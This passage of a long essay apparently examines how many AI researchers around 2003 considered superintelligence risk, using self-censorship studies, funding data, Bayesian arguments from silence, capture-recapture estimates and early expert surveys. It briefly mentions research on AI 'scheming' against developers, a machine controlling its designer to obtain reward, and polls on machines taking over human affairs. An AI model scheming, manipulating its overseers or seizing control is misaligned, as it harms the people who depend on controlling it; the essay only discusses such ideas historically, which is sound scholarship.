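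This study concerns unpublished results, so its percentages don't measure how many AI researchers kept quiet about superintelligence. The emails are more relevant because they show that researchers censor themselves by guessing what colleagues will value, even without a hostile editor. When a researcher never starts a paper, there is no rejection letter to find. The lack of evidence that AI journals rejected papers on the risk therefore does not show that the journals would have welcomed such papers.

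A researcher in 2003 had even less to publish than someone with a null result, because nobody had a machine clever enough to resist correction, so there was no experiment to run. The researcher might think about the problem for an evening and conclude that "this could happen", which is a reasonable opinion but not a finding. FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article on caution in science, observes that even forgiving colleagues prefer a finished paper to a story about taking a risk that did not work out.

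### What conferences accepted

The field's main conferences accepted at least some work on badly stated goals. The AAAI conference accepted Weld and Etzioni's paper on software agents in 1994, and reviewers could assess its method as computer science. Weld and Etzioni could hardly have submitted a paper saying that their agents might one day overpower everybody, since they had no way to show it.

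Computer scientists also had little practice in writing about harm. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give this as one possible reason why there was still so little technical writing on existential risk in 2020. They quote a 2018 appeal from a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. The group compared computing to a medical profession that writes about the benefits of treatments and ignores the side effects, and it asked reviewers to demand that papers discuss both benefits and harms. Since the group still had to ask for this in 2018, papers from 2003 are unlikely to contain such discussion.

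Critch and Krueger also suggest that some papers may not mention the concern about existential risk that motivated them. Most work that could help with existential risk is also useful for ordinary safety problems, and authors tend to explain it by the ordinary problems because they are more concrete. Someone who wanted to prevent a superintelligence from misreading its goal could write a paper about a robot that misreads an instruction, and readers wouldn't learn the motive. Critch and Krueger offer this as an explanation and have no count of such papers. We also can't use it to conclude that many authors from the early 2000s were concerned about superintelligence unless letters or interviews reveal that they were.

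### Fear for one's reputation

The study closest in date draws on interviews from 2002 and 2003, within the years in dispute. The sociologist Joanna Kempner asked 41 researchers at leading American universities about work that they or their colleagues had avoided because it was too sensitive or controversial. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Perlis and Merz, 2005), a short paper in *Science* with the same main title as the 2011 article, reports that 42 per cent of the researchers, about 17 people, said that others had tried to censure their work.

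Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, but the researchers said informal pressure affected them most. Some worked on mice or yeast instead of dogs because they feared animal-rights activists. Others had avoided studies of drugs and alcohol that might cause moral outrage. One told Kempner, "I would like to lunatic-proof my life as much as possible." Kempner and colleagues add in their fuller account that researchers cited the expectation of punishment more often than any other constraint. They learned what to avoid from stories about colleagues who had lost funding or left the field.

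This is evidence about unpursued questions, but it is hard to generalize from. Kempner's team chose fields in which they expected controversy, and they warned that the percentages did not apply to science in general. They interviewed 41 of the 95 people they approached, and only one was a computer scientist. The team had included computer science because some of its work, such as encryption, matters to national security.

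Researchers can also keep studying a topic but describe it in different words. In 2003, members of Congress and a Christian lobbying group attacked a set of NIH grants, many of them for research on sex and drug use, and Kempner later surveyed the scientists involved. Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* reports that more than half of the 82 who answered in 2005 and 2006 left words such as "homosexual" and "needle exchange" out of funding requests. Cox (2008), in *'Chilling Effect'*, a news report on the same research, puts the number of scientists Kempner approached at 157. Someone who searched their applications for the missing words would have wrongly concluded that they had lost interest in the work.

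In October 2005 John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that, when AI's reputation was at its lowest, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being seen as wild-eyed dreamers. The same year Nils Nilsson, a retired Stanford professor and AI pioneer, argued for building general-purpose machines that could learn any job. He titled his paper *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, apparently because he expected readers to react that way. Minsky had been blunter in 2003, when he told an audience in Boston that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s".

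All of this concerned the ambition to build AGI, not its dangers, but a warning about superintelligence implies that somebody might build one. Colleagues who remembered the broken promises of earlier decades would have heard such a warning as another promise. Legg recalled in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the lunatic fringe. He said this years later, after his side had gained standing, but it fits what Markoff and Nilsson wrote at the time.

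In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics wrote off work on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared the suspicion to being wary of someone who wants to recruit you to their religion.

Stigma can distort what researchers say openly as well as how much they publish. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* describes a survey of 470 professors who judged ten controversial conclusions in psychology. For every conclusion, some were certain that it was true and others were certain that it was false. Those more confident that the conclusions were true reported more self-censorship, so open discussion would understate how many psychologists believed them. If worry about superintelligence was embarrassing among AI researchers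 in 2003, open discussion would have understated it in the same way, though no one measured this at the time.

Scientists leave out much of what they have considered mostly because they censor themselves. *A Behavioral Scientist’s Take on the Dangers of Self-Censorship in Science* (Social Science Space, 2024) quotes the behavioural scientist Cory Clark and 38 co-authors, who concluded that scientists often drive censorship in science, mainly to protect themselves.

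There is one direct report of such worries in AI. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, recalls the response to a paper he wrote with Federico Pistono on how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI. Some senior researchers contacted them, concerned about how such a publication might affect the future development and funding of AI research. He also lists "Keep it Quiet" among the objections to discussing AI risk. People who make this objection fear that public discussion would bring regulation, or another collapse in funding like those of the 1970s and 1980s.

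The story shows that some established researchers worried that a paper on AI risk would harm their field, and wrote to Yampolskiy and Pistono about it. But Yampolskiy doesn't name the researchers or say how many there were, and he is an advocate who regards most scepticism about AI risk as mistaken. He and Pistono published the paper despite the objections in 2016, when the subject was far more prominent than in 2003. The paper also dealt with malicious designers, so a researcher could object to it without having any view on whether an obedient machine with a bad goal is dangerous.

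### Too obvious, or too early

Researchers leave some knowledge unpublished because everyone in their field is supposed to have it already. One of Kempner's interviewees said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen." People who share such a rule have little reason to write a paper about it. A historian who searched microbiology journals for the rule might rarely find it stated and wrongly conclude that microbiologists were careless.

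AI researchers may have had a few unwritten rules of this kind, such as that programs do what you tell them and not what you want, which every programmer learns from experience. But there is no evidence from the early 2000s that they also took the rest of the argument for granted. Russell and Norvig presented human extinction in 2003 as a possibility that needed discussion, and Hibbard argued for ten days in 2006 about whether his own design was dangerous, which people don't usually do over something obvious.

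The opposite judgement, that it was too early, has much better support. McCarthy made it in 1972 when he called existing machines too primitive to be dangerous, and Broderick expected most of the field to make it in 2000. Yampolskiy puts "Too Far" first in his list of objections. A researcher can consider a danger, decide that it is real but a century away, and have nothing to publish because the practical conclusion is to wait.

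It is hard to find out afterwards how often this happened. Kempner, Perlis and Merz first planned a questionnaire to measure how frequently scientists avoid topics, but in ten trial interviews few researchers could easily recall deciding not to pursue a line of work. Researchers, they wrote, "generally had little insight into what they do not do, and why". They replaced the questionnaire with long interviews, in which Kempner could explain the question and ask for examples. The people in the trials were describing their current careers, and someone who dropped a passing thought about superintelligence in 2003 is even less likely to remember doing so.

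### Opinions need no grant

Most of these obstacles apply to research, and publishing an opinion takes far fewer resources than running a research programme. Goertzel and Hibbard had used mailing lists and a newsletter. Nobody needed an NSF grant to write a magazine essay or add a page to a textbook. Many senior AI researchers had tenure, so their universities could not easily dismiss them for odd opinions. Moravec had written books about machines replacing humanity while working at one of the world's leading robotics institutes.

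Scientists who fail to get a particular grant also keep publishing. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, examined all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent, which implies that the researchers would have published about fourteen papers without it. Jacob and Lefgren think the effect is small because the market for research money is competitive, so losing one grant matters less when others are available.

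The finding doesn't contradict Myers, because he measured what scientists work on, while Jacob and Lefgren measured how much they publish. An AI researcher without money for a strange topic would probably have published nearly as much, but on a topic such as speech recognition. One of those fourteen papers could have been a short essay on where the field was heading. Lack of funding therefore explains why nobody ran a laboratory on controlling superintelligent machines in 2003, but it doesn't explain well why so few researchers had published even a paragraph on the subject.

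Concern about reputation explains somewhat more. Tenure protects a professor's job but not the next grant, the respect of colleagues or the careers of students. One researcher Kempner interviewed described a graduate student who lost a job offer after the employer learned of the student's work on a study of race and intelligence. Half of her 41 interviewees were full professors, yet most of the 41 worked hard to avoid controversy. A few relished it, as Warwick seems to have done. A field with thousands of members should contain some people like that, and in AI several of them did write about machines overtaking humanity.

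Fear of ridicule explains only why worried researchers kept quiet. A researcher who had found a flaw in the argument would have risked little by publishing a rebuttal, since most colleagues would have agreed. Samuel published one in 1960. Yet detailed rebuttals from AI researchers in the early 2000s are about as hard to find as warnings. Those who had rejected the argument may have thought it too silly or remote to answer. It is also possible that few had considered it long enough to find a flaw. Bengio's former student and Karnofsky both reported this about the researchers they met a decade later.

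The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that funding explains the whole silence. It also makes it unlikely that a large number of AI researchers were seriously alarmed, because someone who believes their own field may destroy humanity has a much stronger reason to spend a weekend on an essay than someone who finds the idea mildly interesting. Researchers may still have had private thoughts about the risk, since most people never publish most of their opinions on anything.

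### What happened when money arrived

Little money was available for work on AI risk even a decade after the period in dispute. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists about $1.2 million in 2014 revenue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) and an annual budget of about $1 million for the Future of Humanity Institute. GiveWell judged that mainstream computer scientists had given potential risks from advanced AI limited attention before an open letter on the subject at the beginning of 2015.

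That year the businessman Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, asked for proposals and received more than 300, for a total of nearly $100 million. The number of proposals doesn't show how many of the applicants had been worried for years and had only lacked money.

Judging by the amounts requested, many applicants probably did not have to move far from their earlier work. The average request was at most about $330,000, less than a tenth of what Myers estimated it takes to move a medical scientist 30 per cent of the way to a new topic, though AI research is cheaper to redirect. The call covered program verification, computer security, liability law, autonomous weapons, privacy and the labour market, as well as control of advanced AI. A specialist in program verification could therefore apply with a project much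 like their last one. The 300 applications show that many researchers were willing to connect their work to the subject once someone offered to pay for it, but not how many had considered superintelligence beforehand, let alone in 2003.

Funding has since grown. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI between January 2024 and about the end of 2025, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. That is roughly $100 million a year, more than forty times the combined annual figure for the two institutes a decade earlier. Applications to MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years.

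Under these conditions, publications may exaggerate how worried researchers are. Students need supervisors and supervisors need grants, so both have reason to describe their work as safety research whatever they think of superintelligence. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Researchers may still do excellent work for such reasons, but the number of papers they publish would partly reflect the number of grants available.

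Myers found a similar pattern in medicine. Scientists who won a targeted NIH grant moved their publications towards the grant's topic, and the change faded after four to five years. Someone who judged the scientists' main interests by their papers would have concluded that they became enthusiastic about the topic and then lost interest for no clear reason.

Self-interest can also bias people toward either view of the risk. Yampolskiy argues that people whose careers depend on building AI find it difficult to accept that it may be unsafe. By the same reasoning, people whose salaries depend on the danger will find it difficult to conclude that it is small. Critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, complained in a 2025 paper that a small, tight-knit group of overlapping authors had written most of the papers that claim to find it. When the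 same few people write several papers, their view can appear to be widely shared.

Much of today's safety research is also missing from journals. Some authors publish mainly on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities told him they avoided the usual venues because the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy. Someone who judged the field by its journals would miss many of these researchers, even though they have money, colleagues and readers.

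Researchers at the AI companies still fear the consequences, even though the funding has changed. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously for fear of professional retaliation, described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected trouble getting a paper cleared wondered why they should start the project at all. A former researcher there also said that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks.

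## How much does silence in the literature prove?

Since researchers publish only some of what they consider, a short list of authors has two possible explanations. Perhaps few researchers considered the risk, or perhaps many did and hardly any of them published. The same formula covers both cases:

expected number of authors = size of the field × share who considered the risk × chance that someone who considered it published

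Suppose the field had 10,000 members and 20 of them published something about the risk. (All the figures in these examples are illustrative.) If 2 per cent of the field had considered the risk, then one in ten of those 200 people published. If 40 per cent had, then one in 200 of those 4,000 people published.

| Chance of publishing | Researchers who considered the risk | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|
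| 50% | 40 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 200 | 2% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 40% |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 100% |

Every row gives 20 authors, so counting authors can't tell us which row is correct. A more thorough search would not help much. If it found 40 authors, the last row would become impossible and the other shares would double, but they would remain in the same ratio to one another. Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate the size of a hidden population. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that a single count of the people observed can't determine both how many people there are and how likely each was to be observed.

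The chance of publishing is also an average, and alarmed researchers may have been much more likely to publish than the rest. Suppose 4,000 researchers had considered the risk. A hundred of them were alarmed, and 15 of those published. The other 3,900 had thought about it only briefly, and 5 of those published. Three-quarters of those who published would then be alarmed, compared with 2.5 per cent of everyone who had considered the risk, so the published opinions would be a poor guide to what the rest thought.

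### Estimating the chance of publishing

A historian could make progress by separately estimating how likely researchers were to publish their views on the risks of superintelligence. This would mean finding researchers whose private views are known from sources other than their publications, and counting how many of them published those views.

The nine researchers at Villa Serbelloni in 1972 are a small test case. Michie asked them all about machine takeover, and only he is known to have published an account of the discussion soon afterwards. One in nine is 11 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent interval for such a small group runs from about 0.3 to 48 per cent, which includes both the 10 per cent and the 0.5 per cent in the table.

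Evidence from fifty researchers would be far more informative. If each had a 10 per cent chance of publishing, the probability that none did would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance, it would be about 78 per cent. But archives mostly collect the papers of eminent people, who probably publish more readily than their colleagues. A historian who relied on archives might therefore overestimate the chance of publishing and underestimate how many researchers had considered the risk.

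### Two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists of names. Suppose 20 researchers discuss the risk in print, 30 discuss it in talks and letters, and 6 do both. Six of the 30 speakers, or a fifth, also appear in print. If print catches a fifth of everyone, the 20 people in print are a fifth of the total, which is therefore 100:

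20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100

The two lists contain 44 different people, so the estimate implies that another 56 appear on neither.

The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which estimated infections from two medical databases, used a formula adjusted for small numbers. Here that formula gives (21 × 31 ÷ 7) − 1 = 92, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 46 to 138. The method also requires a clearly defined population and reliable matching of names. People on mailing lists sometimes use pseudonyms, and if a historian failed to match two of the six people on both lists, the simple estimate would rise from 100 to 150.

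A more serious difficulty is that people who speak about a subject are probably also more likely to write about it. Suppose 440 researchers had considered the risk. Of the 40 who are outspoken, 12 write about it and 20 speak about it, including 6 who do both. Of the 400 who are reticent, 8 write, 10 speak and none do both. The lists again contain 20 and 30 names, with 6 in common, so the estimate is still 100, less than a quarter of the true number. All 6 shared names come from the outspoken group, which makes the lists seem more complete than they are.

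Medical researchers encounter the same error. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, identifies it as a possible problem in French hospital records because the doctors who record a diagnosis are often the ones who report the case elsewhere. The estimate could instead be too high if people who couldn't get a paper accepted turned to mailing lists, because the overlap between the two sources would then be too small.

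A single number, the odds ratio, expresses how strongly the lists depend on each other. It compares the odds that someone who has written about the risk also speaks about it with the odds for someone who has not written about it. In this example,

people on neither list = 56 × odds ratio

If writing and speaking are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the estimate of 100 is right. If the ratio is 3, there are 168 people on neither list and the total is 212. The case of the 440 researchers corresponds to a ratio of about 7. The two lists aren't enough to calculate the ratio, because that also requires the number of people on neither list. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* therefore recommends using at least three sources to test whether lists are independent.

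Even with three lists, a historian has to assume something about the people on none of them. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that models can fit the same lists equally well and still give very different totals. They advise against publishing an estimate unless there is a good reason to believe the assumption behind it.

Capture-recapture has another limit that more lists can't remove. *Female sex workers population size estimation in Rwanda* states that every member of the population must have some chance of being encountered. A researcher who thought about the paperclip machine on the train and told nobody had no chance of appearing on either list. If there were 3,000 such researchers, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100. In terms of the five meanings, capture-recapture can at best estimate how many researchers were willing to *state* a view, and many more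 may have *considered* the risk.

Historians have used related methods to study lost books. The University of Antwerp's *How much medieval literature did we lose?* describes how Mike Kestemont and colleagues treated medieval works as species and the surviving manuscripts as sightings. One of these methods, Chao1, estimates the minimum number of unseen species from the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. If 30 researchers raised the risk once in a mailing-list archive and 9 raised it twice, Chao1 would estimate that at least 30² ÷ (2 × 9) = 50 others might have raised it but do not appear in the archive.

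*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music history, treats the result as a conservative lower bound. The true figure may be well above it. *On the transmission of texts* (2025) simulated how scribes copied manuscripts and how copies disappeared, and found that Chao1 would have put the share of works that survived at twice its true value.

### When silence counts as evidence

Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that a certain researcher had or had not considered the risk by 2003. The historian searches the researcher's publications and finds nothing about it. Let d be the chance that, if the researcher had considered the risk, the search would have found something. By Bayes' rule,

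probability of having considered it, given silence = 0.5 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.5]

If d is 5 per cent, silence lowers the probability that the researcher had considered the risk only from 50 to 48.7 per cent, so it is almost worthless as evidence that they had not. If d is 95 per cent, the probability falls to 4.8 per cent, and the historian can be fairly confident that the researcher had not considered the risk.

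Failing to find evidence counts against a claim if that evidence would be more likely were the claim true, but it counts strongly only if the evidence would then be nearly certain. Yudkowsky used fossils to make this point in a passage that the economics site Econlib quotes. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is poor evidence that a creature never lived.

The silence of many researchers can be much stronger evidence than the silence of one. If 40 per cent of a field of 10,000 had considered the risk, and we knew that each of them had a 10 per cent chance of publishing on it, we should expect about 400 authors. Finding only 20 would practically rule out the 40 per cent figure. But if the chance of publishing was 0.5 per cent, we should expect about 20 authors.

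If two people disagree about how likely researchers were to publish their thoughts on the risks, they will therefore disagree about what the silence means, even if their arithmetic is correct. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) argues similarly that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence.

The philosopher Timothy McGrew divides the chance of finding evidence of an event into three parts. As Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, a writer has to notice the event, record it and leave a record that survives and reaches historians. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50 to 79 per cent. If each has a 67 per cent chance, the probability rises to less than 60 per cent. For the AI researchers, the second step is the weak one, because they had many reasons not to publish.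 The third step is not certain either, because the authors' vocabulary varied so much.

Relying on a later writer's silence adds three more steps to the inference. Milstead considers a Victorian argument that an early bishop did not know certain gospels because a church historian, writing two centuries later, did not report him mentioning them. If each of the six steps has a 60 per cent chance of holding, the historian's silence raises the probability that the bishop did not know the gospels only from 50 to about 51 per cent. Inferring that a researcher was unconcerned because Alexander's list of concerned researchers does not name them has the same problem.

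Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, adds that the absence of evidence is informative only if somebody has looked for it. In another of his examples, a person finds no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. This normally suggests that no bear has come by, but it suggests nothing if a friend covers up any tracks that appear. Fear for one's reputation has a similar effect, though it suppresses most, but not all, statements of concern. The silence of AI researchers is therefore still some evidence, but much weaker than it would be if they had felt free to speak.

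How much silence proves also depends on the type of document. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) gives the conditions for a sound argument from silence that John Lange drew from texts on historical method in 1966. The author must have intended to list every event of a certain kind, and the missing event must be one that the author could not have overlooked. A paper on speech recognition does not meet these conditions, since nobody writes one to list everything that worries them about AI.

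Russell and Norvig's section on risks in 2003 and the AAAI panel's report of 2009 both discussed the dangers of AI, but neither treated a badly stated goal as a separate danger. That omission is better evidence of inattention than the same omission in thousands of technical papers. But Michie's article in *Nature*, which described the dangers discussed at a meeting, left out the reward button that McCarthy had described to him in a letter, so even a document meant to describe the dangers can omit one that its author knew about.

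### What each side has to show

The claim that AI researchers thought about the risk privately is compatible with any amount of silence in print, so it can be tested only if it predicts traces somewhere else, such as in email. Suppose a historian could read the messages that 100 randomly chosen AI researchers sent between 2000 and 2005, and that a quarter of those who had considered the risk mentioned it in a message. The historian should find about ten people who mentioned it if 40 per cent had considered it, but probably one or none if 2 per cent had.

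If a very high share of researchers had considered the argument by 2003, there should also be remarks about it in places where commenting takes little effort, such as lecture slides, reading lists, book reviews and questions after talks. These should come from people who worked on vision or speech as well as from those who wanted to build AGI. Researchers should also have had specific replies when somebody raised the argument with them. Karnofsky and a former student of Bengio's both expected such replies in the 2010s and mostly did not find them. The argument was better known by then, so their experience counts against a very high share in 2003, though neither man questioned a representative sample.

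Someone who claims that researchers considered the risk privately can explain each missing record by saying that people were afraid, forgot or deleted their email. Some of these explanations may be true, but if every missing record is explained this way, no discovery could count against the claim. The silence can't be used as evidence for the claim either. If silence made it more likely that a researcher had considered the risk, then by Bayes' rule publishing a paper on the risk would have to make it less likely, even though such a paper shows that its author had considered it.

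Silence in the literature is strong evidence that nobody thought about the risk only if researchers who did think about it were very likely to publish on it. In the example of the single researcher, the chance of publishing had to be about 95 per cent to bring the probability that the researcher had considered the risk below 5 per cent. Nothing we know about how researchers choose their topics supports such a high figure, and McCarthy's letter is a clear counterexample.

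The literature's silence is much better evidence that few researchers were alarmed by the risk than that few had considered it, because alarmed researchers had more reason to publish than others did. If all 20 authors were alarmed, and a fifth of alarmed researchers published, then about 100 of the field's 10,000 researchers were alarmed, or 1 per cent. If only one in twenty published, about 400 were alarmed, or 4 per cent.

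The scarcity of rebuttals is weak evidence that researchers had no answer to the argument, because in 2003 hardly anyone was publicly asking them for one. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* analyses cases in which people fail to deny something unflattering. Someone who wants to deny a claim but feels bound to be accurate may stay silent because they don't believe the denial. AI researchers had a motive to say that their work was safe, but this reasoning applies only to people whom someone has challenged.

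### How well had they considered it?

Suppose historians did establish that 4,000 of the 10,000 researchers had considered the risk. Some would have watched a film about hostile robots and wondered for a minute whether it could happen. If a quarter of the 4,000 had thought about the problem of a badly stated goal, and a tenth of those had tested the usual objections, only 100 people would have examined the argument carefully. Some of them might have concluded that the danger was real but gone back to work because they saw nothing useful to do about it.

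Treating the field's silence as an expert verdict against the argument means relying on those 100 people, so we would need to know what they concluded. The other 3,900 would add little evidence, especially if most of them had dismissed the danger for the same reason. If thousands of researchers had each thought that people could simply switch the machine off, they would all have been relying on one objection, which Good had answered in 1970.

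## What did the surveys closest to the period find?

No known survey from 2000 to 2005 asked AI researchers about the danger of superintelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, knew of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when human-level AI would arrive. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list kept by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has twelve entries up to 2013. The only one from 2000 to 2005 is a 2005 poll of technology experts, few of whom worked in AI. Both searches were for surveys about arrival dates, so they could have missed one that asked only about danger.

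Estimates of what researchers thought in 2003 therefore have to rely on polls taken before and after the period. The dates in the table are median estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, and each pollster defined human-level AI differently.

| Year | People polled | Answers | Median date | Question about danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists in or near AI | 67 | About 50 years away | Yes |
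| 2005 | Experts on emerging technologies | 26 | 2085 | No, only about benefit |
| 2006 | Audience at the AI@50 conference | 123 | More than 50 years away | None published |
| 2007 | Acquaintances of Bruce Klein | 888 | 2030–2050 | None reported |
| 2009 | Participants at an AGI conference | 21 | 2040 | Yes |
| 2011 | Participants at a conference on machine intelligence | 35 | 2050 | Yes |
| 2011–12 | Alexander Kruel's interviewees | 37 | 2035 | Yes |
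| 2012–13 | Four groups, two of them AI researchers at large | 170 | 2040 | Yes |

### The takeover question of 1972

Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to AI how many years would pass before a computer showed intelligence "at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives figures read from his graph: 18 answers of 20 years or less, 19 of 50 years and 25 of more than 50. It labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. About 60 per cent of those who answered therefore expected human-level AI within 50 years.

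Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

So many people in the field said in 1972 that the risk was more than negligible, and no later poll of AI researchers before 2009 is known to have included the question. But Michie did not report how many people answered it. If all 67 did, more than 30 thought the risk was more than negligible, but if only 20 did, the number was about 10. Those who skipped the question may have found it silly.

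These researchers stated a view by choosing a word from a list, which takes a few seconds, and they may not have considered the matter for longer than that. Michie's question also didn't specify how the machines would take over. A respondent could have been thinking of robots that rebel, which Samuel had ruled out in 1960, or of a machine that controls its designer to get its reward, which McCarthy described in his letter. Most of those polled expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

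### Dates without dangers, 2005 to 2007

The one poll from within the period, Bainbridge's *Survey of NBIC Applications* (2005), covered 76 possible inventions rather than AI in particular. It asked 26 contributors to a series of reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to estimate when each invention would arrive and rate its benefit from 0 to 10. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, they expected machines functionally equivalent to the human brain in 2085 and rated their benefit 5.6. They gave 8.3 to instant access to information suited to each user. The lower score for the machines may reflect some worry, but it could also mean that the contributors thought them less useful.

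Among polls that included many AI researchers, the closest to the period took place at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the field's founding meeting. The audience included all the surviving participants of the 1956 meeting, other prominent researchers and DARPA-funded graduate students. Over three days the organisers asked them 39 multiple-choice questions, but did not publish the results. Müller, who had attended, later obtained them, and he and Bostrom published the answers to three of the questions, all about dates.

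In one question, 123 people voted on the earliest that machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Only 23, or 19 per cent, expected it within 50 years, even though asking for the earliest date should encourage early answers.

The phrase "every other aspect" probably explains many of the "never" votes. A researcher might doubt that a machine could ever simulate grief or a sense of humour and still expect one to plan better than its makers. When the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, 15 of 110 voters said never, and 51, or 46 per cent, said within 50 years. Understanding the brain is not the same as building the machine, but the gap between 46 and 19 per cent is large enough that the lower figure looks like an underestimate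 of how many took the prospect of human-level AI seriously.

In 2007 Bruce Klein, who worked with Goertzel's company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. He received 888 answers, more than all the other polls in the table combined, and the median was between 2030 and 2050. That was at least several years, and perhaps decades, earlier than the date expected by the different group polled a year before. AI Impacts could learn little about Klein's respondents except that they knew an AGI enthusiast, so the large number of answers doesn't make the poll a better guide to the field.

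### Polls of people who expected AGI

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a 2009 survey that again included questions about danger. At the second conference on artificial general intelligence, 21 participants answered on paper and gave their names. The median respondent put even odds on a machine passing the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation) by 2040. The corresponding dates were 2030 for third-grade school exams and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

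Baum and the Goertzels then asked the experts how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the United States military or a for-profit company built the first machine to pass the Turing test. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the experts reached no consensus. Four of the 21 put the probability above 60 per cent whoever built the machine, according to Slashdot's news item *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*

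The question's wording emphasises the owner's intentions, so someone could give a high figure for the military because of what generals might do with an obedient machine. The four who gave high figures for all three developers were more probably worried about the machine itself. They made up 19 per cent of the 21 respondents, but all the respondents had come to a conference devoted to building AGI.

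Two years later, the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on machine intelligence and handed out a questionnaire. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, from about 41 per cent of those present. Respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". The two extremes received the most weight because many respondents gave high probabilities to both rather than only one.

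Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how much each person had thought about these issues before the conference. No other poll in the table is known to have asked a question so close to the one in dispute. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("major research focus"), the average was 3.75, near the level of sustained study, which is unsurprising at an event on the subject. Sandberg and Bostrom called their respondents an "already self-selected group" and advised taking the results with a large grain of salt. Only two of the 35 thought human-level machine intelligence impossible, while 41 per cent of the Dartmouth voters had answered "never" to their more demanding question.

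Eight of the 35 worked in AI or robotics, and the answers did not differ significantly between fields. With such small groups, only a very large difference would have been significant. Self-selection may also have removed most of the disagreement, since an AI researcher and a philosopher who both give up a day to discuss superintelligence may have more in common with each other than with their colleagues.

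Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, interviewed 37 people about risks from AI in 2011 and 2012, and published most of the interviews on LessWrong. They included Nils Nilsson, Shane Legg and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, and about half worked on AGI. He asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. Among those who gave numbers, the median year for a 50% chance was 2035. Because Kruel chose whom to approach, the interviews are useful as evidence of what particular people, such as Nilsson, thought in 2011, but any percentage calculated from them would mainly reflect his choices.

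### AGI enthusiasts and other AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to AGI enthusiasts and to AI researchers at large, which makes it possible to see how much the choice of respondents matters. In 2012 and 2013 they approached about 550 people in four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012
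- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI

They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Then they asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist, and to estimate how likely superintelligence was within the following 30 years and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. The table gives medians for the dates and the chances of superintelligence, and averages in the last two columns.

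| Group | Replies | Even odds of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 30 years after that | Bad or extremely bad effect | Extremely bad effect alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
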